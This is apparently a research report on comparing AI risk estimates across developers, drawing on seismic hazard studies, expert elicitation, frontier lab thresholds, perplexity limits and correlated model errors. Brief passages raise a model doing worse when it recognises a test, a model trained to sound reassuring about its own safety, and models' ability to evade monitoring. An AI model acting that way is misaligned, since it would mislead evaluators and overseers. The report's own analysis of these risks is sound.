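| Evidence | Experts named the data they wanted and received them | Everyone used one database |
| Judging where earthquakes start | Individual experts | Teams of a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist |
| Discussion | No workshops, and little encouragement to talk | Workshops on data and rival hypotheses |
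| Judging how hard the ground shakes | A panel of five experts | The project's own staff |

Livermore's first inquiry, in 1987, found technical reasons why the results differed. The groups had set different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted and used different models of ground shaking, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. As the National Research Council points out, this did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to how the groups had obtained their experts' judgements.

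One of Livermore's five experts on ground shaking gave answers well outside the range of the other four, which had a large effect on the mean. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) noted that median estimates were more stable.

The other main problem concerned two numbers that describe how often earthquakes occur. Seismologists use the equation log₁₀N = a − bM, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a sets the overall number, and b determines how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. An expert who raises b must usually raise a as well to keep matching the earthquakes on record. The NRC reports that the lack of this correlation in the experts' answers was an important cause of the gap.

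Suppose, in an invented example, that experts are unsure of a by 0.5 and of b by 0.1, but know the rate of magnitude 5 earthquakes well. If a and b move together to preserve that rate, the uncertainty at magnitude 6 is only 0.1 on the log scale, or a factor of 1.3. If the analyst treats a and b as independent, the uncertainty is 0.78, or a factor of six. The extra uncertainty also raises the mean to about five times the median, although no expert has said large earthquakes are more common. AI analysts could make the same mistake by asking separately about the number of attackers and their chance of success.

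According to the National Research Council, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors once Livermore had corrected for these problems. But the NRC later reported that Livermore's mean estimates remained systematically higher for shaking expected once every 10,000 to one million years, the range that usually contributes most to a reactor's earthquake risk.

### The SSHAC procedure

In 1993, the NRC, the DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to reconcile the two studies, but the committee decided it would be more useful to write a better method. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that differences between such studies came from procedure and not from technical disagreement.

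They defined four levels of study, from the simplest to the most elaborate. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018, concentrate on Level 3, which most recent studies of nuclear sites have used. A Level 3 study works roughly like this:

1. A small team of evaluators collects the data and holds a workshop to identify the questions that matter most.
2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them, and the evaluators challenge them.
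3. The evaluators build a "logic tree", whose branches are the alternative models and values that they consider defensible, with a weight on each.
4. They calculate the hazard provisionally and hold a third workshop to see which judgements affect it most.
5. They revise the tree and document their reasons. A review panel that has followed the study from the start confirms that they kept to the procedure.

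In ordinary elicitation, analysts assume that experts already know the answers and only need to be questioned well. In a SSHAC study, evaluators are expected to learn as the study proceeds and must represent the views that the whole field could defend, not just their own. This is hard for scientists who have spent years promoting one model. In a study of earthquakes at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to remind people of their roles.

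This procedure requires experts with outlying views to defend them. Evaluators give an extreme view a branch on the tree if good evidence supports it. Otherwise they must leave it out, and the NRC tells them not to include it with a tiny weight just to appear inclusive. A correct minority view may be hard to defend with the evidence available at the time, so the procedure could exclude it.

PEGASOS, the first study outside the United States to use the most elaborate level, covered four Swiss nuclear sites. Its mean estimates were higher than those of studies from about 15 years earlier, and its sponsor complained that the method kept adding uncertainty without limit. The project's own analysis attributed most of the increase to mistakes in the older studies. PEGASOS also asked a panel to judge soil properties that the NRC thinks it would have been better to measure. The NRC concluded that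 expert judgement should not replace data that people could reasonably collect. This is a good rule for AI developers who might otherwise ask experts about things they could test in a trial with novices.

Later joint studies brought a more fundamental change. The NRC sponsored regional models of earthquake sources and ground shaking for the central and eastern United States, which plant owners can adopt and refine for local faults and soil. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC asked the owners of all operating US reactors to reassess their earthquake hazard, and they used Level 3 studies to do it.

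This makes estimates for different plants much more comparable, since they all use the same judgements. It also means the old disagreement has disappeared partly because nobody is producing a rival estimate for the region. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, so it relies on the procedure and the review panel.

The time this takes would be a problem for AI. A SSHAC-like study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain took ten experts about two and a half years. Later studies there, with narrower questions and panels of four or five experts, took about a year each.

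### Nine cybersecurity experts

The most detailed expert elicitation on AI is the modified Delphi study behind SaferAI's cyber risk models. Its nine experts followed the IDEA protocol for one ransomware scenario. They worked separately in two rounds over an extended period, met online between rounds, and gave reasons for their estimates. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records at predicting events, led the discussion.

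The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also varied more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of this disagreement is probably real uncertainty about AI that did not yet exist, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart experts' estimates of them can be.

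Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's mean, as one might expect if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the mean and width of range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. An expert at the low end was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it. These correlations do not show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

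Some answers looked like slips. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer on one parameter for every level of AI ability. A good discussion should catch misunderstandings like these without forcing anyone to change a considered opinion.

The study gives all nine experts equal weight, so its mean works like an arithmetic mean and one extreme answer can dominate it, which was also a problem for Livermore. If eight experts' answers implied $10 million of yearly harm and the ninth's implied $1 billion, the mean would be $120 million, and the ninth expert would account for 93% of it. Budnitz and colleagues' sponsors warned against applying equal weights rigidly for this reason. Publishing the result with and without each expert would at least show readers when one expert dominates it.

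Who is questioned can matter even more than how their answers are averaged. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Specialists know more about the technology, but they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. If a protocol lets each developer choose between the two groups, developers' estimates could differ eightfold on a question like this one.

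### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate them for most of their scenarios. The prompt gives each simulated expert a profile, such as the leader of a "red team", which looks for weaknesses in companies' networks by attacking them with permission. The model first analyses the test task and what an AI that could solve it would be able to do. It then proposes a range, checks for overconfidence, considers the practical implications and gives its estimate.

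The simulated experts' probabilities never differed from the human ones by more than 15%. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, and a second round did not noticeably improve their answers. In some cases they predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said it could solve the easier ones too. The humans' estimates of total risk rose steadily, but seeing all the tasks side by side may have encouraged the humans to make them do so.

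In an earlier test, the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. Their estimates also differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the researchers described the same AI system by its scores on two different benchmarks. This consistency is evidence that the method is reproducible, but it doesn't show that the estimates are valid.

All five simulated experts come from one language model with one set of training data. Asking the model to play different people may change which considerations it mentions, but cannot add knowledge it lacks. If the five experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging the answers of 1.2 independent experts would. Developers who all used the same model would in effect be questioning one expert, and would get closely matching answers.

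The language model also belongs to the class of systems it is judging. Its developer has trained it in how to talk about AI, and may have taught it to be modest about its abilities or reassuring about its safety. A developer should therefore not rely on its own model to estimate the risk from that model's successor. The language model's lower estimates of harm in the cyber study may still have been right, and human experts who work for developers have conflicts of interest too.

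Cooke's method suits language models in one respect, because they can answer hundreds of seed questions without fatigue. The questions would have to concern events after the models' training ended, so that the answers could not be in their training data. Developers could then weight simulated experts by their results and use models from several companies instead of one.

### Comparable answers and independent ones

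Common wording, evidence and averaging rules remove differences that have nothing to do with risk, without pressing experts to agree. Discussion improves the estimate when experts discover that they have answered different questions, but it can also lead them to defer to whoever speaks best. Developers could publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones, with the reason for each large change, so that readers can tell which of these happened.

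Even with a perfect protocol, separate panels would give somewhat different results by chance. If individual experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 on a base-10 log scale, and each developer takes the geometric mean of nine experts' estimates, two panels judging the same system would typically differ by about a factor of two. Sharing one panel would remove that difference, but developers would lose the chance to notice the panel's errors by comparing it with another.

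Researchers have compared protocols directly at least once. Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues (2001), in *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2*, applied five structured methods to the same problem in severe reactor accidents and designed measures to compare them. Their second phase, on developing scenarios, reached only a preliminary stage.

AI developers could test a protocol by convening two panels that follow it, see the same evidence and never meet. If the panels agreed closely, developers could be fairly confident that the estimate did not depend on which experts were chosen. If the panels' estimates differed tenfold, a regulator should not treat a threefold difference in estimated risk between two companies' systems as real.

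## Common thresholds and yardsticks for several developers

An error in a risk estimate matters most when a developer uses the estimate to decide whether it must add safeguards or hold back a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds for such decisions based on risk, model capabilities, or training compute. Companies use both risk and capability thresholds, sometimes for the same danger, so a system can cross one company's threshold but not another's.

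### How three companies word their thresholds

The table summarises wording that Anterola and colleagues collected from frameworks published by Anthropic (early 2026), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and OpenAI (April 2025).

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws. Critical: does similar work alone against many of the best-defended systems |
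| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself |
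| Automated AI research | AI doubles the rate of progress | Progress accelerates "substantially" from historical rates | A generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm its system adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the system can do, with no baseline for comparison. A system that can automate a whole attack but is available to only 50 vetted researchers would meet OpenAI's High threshold, though it would probably add too little harm to meet Google DeepMind's.

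Anthropic's framework used to list cyberattacks as a danger for which it had not yet set a threshold, but Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. When GPT-5.5 came out that April, OpenAI classified it as High in cyber capability, added safeguards and started a programme for approved users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out the same month, did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold for it to cross. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders could not know in advance which test result would require them.

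The companies' lower biological thresholds are much more alike, yet their decisions differed. Anthropic has provisionally treated its threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold while saying it lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. These decisions may reflect differences between the systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI acted as a precaution, and a company that waited for proof could report a different result for the same system.

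Anthropic does not take its own upper threshold literally. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that "many models already" give the significant help the threshold describes if the wording is taken at face value, but that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about. It said it would probably revise the wording. Companies could adopt the same threshold wording and still disagree about what it covers.

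Meetings have not yet produced common thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a report on risk categories and thresholds in 2025. The same year, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative reported on a meeting where experts from government, companies, universities and civil society began work on common risk tiers but left a complete standard for later.

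### A fixed or a moving baseline

OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological threats is fixed, while Meta's baseline shifts with rivals' releases. Meta's critical threshold, which Stelling and colleagues quote, applies if a system would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios, and Meta's system would not do so if a rival had already released one that enables the same scenario.

The case for a moving baseline is that it measures the difference that releasing or withholding a system would make. Withholding a system does little good if attackers can download an equally useful one. A moving baseline is also easier to test against, because researchers can compare people using the new system with people using existing AI. People with no experience of AI are getting harder to find.

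However, if the baseline moves with each release, a system's estimate depends on which company releases first. Suppose two companies build identical systems that attackers would use interchangeably. The first release adds $20 million of harm a year and the second adds nothing, so the systems get different estimates, even though comparable methods should give them the same one.

Small increases in harm can also add up when the baseline moves with each release. Suppose the limit is $10 million of added harm per release, and ten releases in a row each add $8 million. All ten pass, even though the total reaches $80 million. With a fixed baseline, the second release would fail because it brings the total to $16 million.

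With a fixed baseline, once freely downloadable AI has pushed harm above the limit, every later system of similar ability is over the limit too, and the threshold no longer helps anyone decide whether to release a particular system. Developers could publish estimates against both fixed and moving baselines, but a threshold meant to limit total harm needs the fixed one. If regulators allow a moving baseline at all, it should count only systems that attackers can keep, such as those with published weights, because a company can withdraw a system that runs only on its own servers.

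### From thresholds to dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a "floor", a minimum threshold that all companies would share, although any company could set a stricter one. For cyber and biological misuse, they start from the expected harm that AI adds:

added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

For each kind of attack, N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The subscript is 1 with AI and 0 without it. The multiplier s accounts for release conditions and equals 1 for public access.

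They divide their $500 billion baseline for yearly cybercrime among ten kinds of attack. For example, they assume 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords by phishing, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. The increase across all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

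To bring the total below $1 billion, s can be at most 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, so a company's access controls, filters and monitoring would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm that public access would cause. Anterola and colleagues present this as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any company meets it. The limit on s would be about 7% if the baseline were $100 billion and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

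Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the split is not independent evidence. Some of the figures imply that, even without AI, attackers each year carry out six attacks on critical infrastructure that cost $3 billion each and roughly one national-scale attack that costs $10 billion. Attacks that expensive seem to be much rarer.

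The $67.9 billion also includes only harm from the extra attempts, although the formula allows for AI helping attackers who are already active. If AI raised the success rates of existing attempts at the six less sophisticated kinds of attack to match those of the extra attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion, and s would have to fall to 0.6%.

Other changes lower the figure. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. If defenders used AI to cancel all the added harm from low-skilled attackers, $18.25 billion would remain. Most of that depends on the 0.60 success rate from the simulated network attack. Replacing it with the 0.084 that the researchers got by multiplying stages leaves about $2.8 billion. The total falls below $1 billion, to about $0.55 billion, only if the lowest baseline is used along with both changes. The conclusion that harm from public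 access exceeds $1 billion a year is therefore fairly robust.

However, the $1 billion in California's law applies to a single incident, and only two of the ten kinds of attack cost that much per success. Anterola and colleagues' figures imply that AI adds about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one every 380 years. The same inputs can therefore put a system 68 times over a yearly limit or give it a 1-in-380 chance each year of causing the kind of incident the law describes. The law doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident, so a common threshold would have to include one.

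### A cyber floor that one success can trigger

Under the proposed cyber floor, a system crosses the lowest level if it completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and its developer must then strengthen its safeguards. Every attempt uses the same software and a budget of 100 million tokens. The floor does not use the dollar estimate, and the test does not measure most of the harm included in that estimate. A system that never completed the attack would still get an estimate of $49.9 billion, mainly from phishing and other simple crimes.

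The last column of the table gives an exact 95% confidence interval for each system's true success rate.

| System | Release | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 2.5–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

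Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for the three systems that failed every attempt, but there were too few attempts to establish that.

They also want to stop one lucky run from deciding the result. Under their rule, a system crosses the floor only if the lower end of its exact confidence interval is above zero. But a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. With one success in n attempts, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.0025% for a thousand. The rule therefore requires only one success.

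More attempts also make a system more likely to cross the floor. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues want developers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but a developer could choose a low number. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts.

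One could reasonably argue that a single real success is enough to justify safeguards, since attackers can keep trying, but then the rule would not need a confidence interval. To guard against luck, the rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive value, with the same number of attempts for every company. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would cross the floor if that value were 1%, but only Mythos Preview would cross it at 5%.

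Under the proposed rule, both systems crossed the lowest threshold in April 2026. Later, stronger systems such as GPT-6.2 almost certainly cross it too. This threshold can therefore no longer distinguish between the leading systems, although it could still show when developers further behind need stronger safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues suggest higher levels for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets. They think AI has already reached the level for finding flaws in open-source software, where one group of AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws. But they do not give pass marks for the higher levels, so two companies could still disagree about whether a system had reached them.

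### Why there is no biological floor

Nobody has measured the quantities needed for a biological floor. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have almost never happened, so N is close to zero, nobody has observed P, and h is hypothetical.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evading detection. They looked for a test that AI has not mastered, that several companies accept and that covers the whole attack, but found none. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leading systems score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only skills relevant to enhancement.

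Anthropic's trials with human participants cover more of the attack, but other companies cannot replicate them. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also do worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

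For now, Anterola and colleagues describe only what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A system would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the overall improvement exceeded a set figure, such as a doubling. The improvement would also have to come mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery, where physical obstacles and a lack of practical skill stop most attackers.

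This proposal uses the high end of the range of estimates, while the cyber rule uses the low end, so greater uncertainty makes a system more likely to cross the biological floor and less likely to cross the cyber floor. If experts' median estimate is a 1.5-fold improvement, the system might cross the biological floor if they are very unsure, but not if they are more confident in the same median. More caution about biology is defensible because a pandemic could be far worse than a cyberattack, but a company that crosses one floor and not the other may do so only because the standards of proof differ.

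The focus on certain stages is harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues argue that improvements in planning would leave the overall chance of success unchanged, but their model multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage. Suppose AI raises the chance of planning an attack successfully from 0.3 to 0.9, and the chance of completing all the remaining stages is 0.001. The overall chance triples, from 0.0003 to 0.0009. That is still small, but a floor based on relative improvement should count the increase.

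### Measuring the speed of AI progress

Nobody can yet trace the harm from automated AI research step by step, so for this danger Anterola and colleagues measure speed. A company's system crosses the floor if the company's progress is at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months:

(C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5r₀

C₁ and C₂ are the capability scores of an older and a newer system, t₁ and t₂ are their release dates, and r₀ is the earlier trend. The scores would come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and can add harder ones as AI systems master the old ones. The period used to calculate r₀ must stay fixed, because if it kept being extended to include newer, faster progress, a break from the trend might never show up.

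The researchers derive this floor by comparing Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's. Suppose the normal rate is 16 points a year. Anthropic's threshold doubles that rate for a year, which adds 16 points. OpenAI's multiplies it by five for three months, which gives 20 points instead of 4 and so also adds 16. But the thresholds do not apply to the same systems. For example, if AI tripled the rate for a year, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not reach the common floor.

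Anterola and colleagues tested the floor on Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 134 days after Opus 4.5 had scored 145, a rise of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the trend of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well below five times. The researchers read the scores off a chart, but an error of one point in every score would still leave the ratio between 2.1 and 3.4.

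The choice of baseline period matters more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Anterola and colleagues' baseline falls almost entirely after that date. If Anthropic's earlier progress was slower by the same proportion, a baseline from before April 2024 would raise the ratio to about 5.1, and Mythos Preview would cross the floor. The researchers accept either 2024 or 2018–2024 as the baseline period, so their proposal leaves open a choice that could change the result.

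The measure also shows only how fast a company progressed before its newest system was available to help. It does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, because more staff or computing power could have the same effect.

Data from inside companies could help to separate these causes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. But outsiders may not be able to check these measurements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors were able to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even full access might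 not show which one is right.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their systems by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on choosing benchmarks. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

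A model's loss is the average of −ln(p) over the test text, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

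Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (reported on 30 November in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

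A developer can measure loss before the later stages of training, and loss can give warning before anyone knows which dangerous abilities to test for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

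The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures from Kaplan's reply, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

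GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, which equals more than a year of progress at the baseline rate that Anterola and colleagues use. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress in those years.

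Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki had already proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants several measures too, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies are closer on this than the exchange might suggest, but neither has yet persuaded the other to accept a particular limit.

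Even loss is not yet comparable between companies, because each measures it on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 400 characters. Company A's model divides them into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 80. Company B's divides them into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.65, for a total of 84.5. B's model has the lower loss per token, but A's predicts the text better. Dividing each total by the number of characters gives 0.200 for A and 0.211 for B, which ranks the models correctly.

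An outside evaluator could solve both problems by testing every company's model on the same secret text and reporting loss per character. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside companies, and these evaluators could run the test. The text would have to be new to every model and not resemble one company's code more than another's. The result would be the same whether a company published its model's weights or kept the model on its own servers. A regulator could use the result to decide when to ask for a full risk estimate, but not as a substitute for one.

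## Correlated error under one shared method

Suppose five developers adopt the same method, assess five similar systems and all estimate about $20 million of added harm a year. How strongly their agreement supports that estimate depends on how correlated their errors are.

### How many estimates there really are

If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of only σ² ÷ n. One can therefore ask how many independent estimates would give an equally accurate average:

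effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five estimates with r = 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent estimates. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred would count as 1.66 and the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.67.

The correlation here is between errors, not between estimates. Two good estimates agree because both are close to the truth, which is no reason to discount them. But a regulator who doesn't know the true risk can't observe the errors.

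The spread of the estimates can also mislead. Suppose each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.0 on a base-10 log scale, and the correlation r between any two errors is 0.6. The five estimates will then typically scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of about 0.63. Someone who thought the errors were independent would divide this by √5 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about a factor of two. The average's actual standard error is 0.82, or nearly a factor of seven.

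Adopting one method raises r, the correlation between developers' errors. With the error spreads used earlier, 1.0 for the choice of method and 0.5 for analyst scatter, developers who share a method have an r of 1.0² ÷ (1.0² + 0.5²), or 0.8. Five such estimates count as 1.2 independent ones. Five estimates from separate methods would probably count as fewer than five too, since developers already share tests and experts. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.4, the five would count as 1.9, so sharing a method would lower the count from 1.9 to 1.2 rather than from 5 to 1.2.

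### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have measured how much their models have in common. Modelling groups borrow one another's ideas and code, and many new models are revisions of old ones. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models using only the patterns of temperature or rainfall they produced. Models from the same institution grouped together, as did successive versions of one model and models with versions of the same atmospheric component. A 2013 sequel by Knutti and colleagues, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the next generation of models matched observations better, but most were still strongly tied to their predecessors.

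Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to. For 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, they mapped the difference between each model's simulation of 1979 to 1999 and observations from those years. They then removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models, and measured how similar the remainders were. The 24 models carried about as much information as 7.5 or 9 independent models, depending on which of two counting methods they used. When they left the common error in, one of the methods gave only three to four. A 25th model would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

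These counts come from a different calculation than the formula above. The figure of 7.5 is based on the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between models. For equally correlated estimates, this method gives n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r²), so five estimates with r = 0.6 count as about 2, compared with 1.5 under the earlier formula. The study measured errors in simulating the recent climate, and errors in projecting future warming may be more or less correlated than these.

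Kuma, Bender and Jönsson later tried to correct for ancestry by tracing the code of 167 models, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). The three largest families made up about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. The researchers gave each of the oldest models the same weight and divided it among that model's descendants, so that a family gained no influence by having more members. This lowered the average climate sensitivity of the CMIP6 models by about 0.25°C and hardly changed the CMIP5 average. So the CMIP6 average was high partly because related models with high sensitivity were counted many times.

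Shared code doesn't always produce similar results, though. The six CMIP6 models descended from one British model behaved much alike, but the two largest families had a wide range of climate sensitivities because each group tunes its own version.

*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes a different problem with weighting models by how similar their results are. Two models may resemble each other because both match the observations, and reducing their weight would penalise them for being right. Ideally, models would differ only where the data don't settle the answer. For AI, this means it is a concern if five developers all use one researcher's guess about how well filters work, but not if they all use the same well-measured figure for ransomware payments.

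### The default model that banks shared

Before 2008, many banks and rating agencies used related models to estimate how often borrowers default together. They needed these estimates for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool loans or bonds and divide the income into tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the highest loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The safety of the highest tranche therefore depends heavily on the correlation between defaults.

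The standard model is the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, it gives each borrower a random score that depends partly on a factor common to everyone, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower alone. A borrower whose score falls below a cutoff defaults. In a large pool where each borrower has a 5% chance of default, the chance that more than half default is about 0.13% if the correlation between borrowers' scores is 0.3. If the correlation is 0.6, the chance is about 1.7%, nearly 13 times as high.

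In 2001, the rating agency Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of mortgage, the figure it also used for companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, report that agencies had little data and based such figures largely on judgement. Because the assumed correlations were modest, banks could turn mediocre mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with very large tranches rated AAA, the highest rating. When house prices fell, the mortgages defaulted together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage-related CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

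Accounts differ on how far the shared model caused this. Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* described a formula that investors, banks, rating agencies and regulators had all adopted. MacKenzie and Spears think blaming the formula itself is unreasonable. The banks' derivatives departments, which used it every day, had large losses but survivable ones. The fatal losses came from mortgage CDOs, which the agencies rated mostly with simpler models from the same family. The agencies had also estimated default rates from years when house prices almost always rose, and they analysed mortgage CDOs in much the same way as corporate ones.

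Most of the modellers who gave MacKenzie and Spears an opinion of the Gaussian copula before the crisis were highly critical of it, but they kept using it because their banks' accountants and risk controllers did. A monthly service compared each bank's prices for invented CDOs with those of other banks, so a bank with a better model could look as if it had made a mistake.

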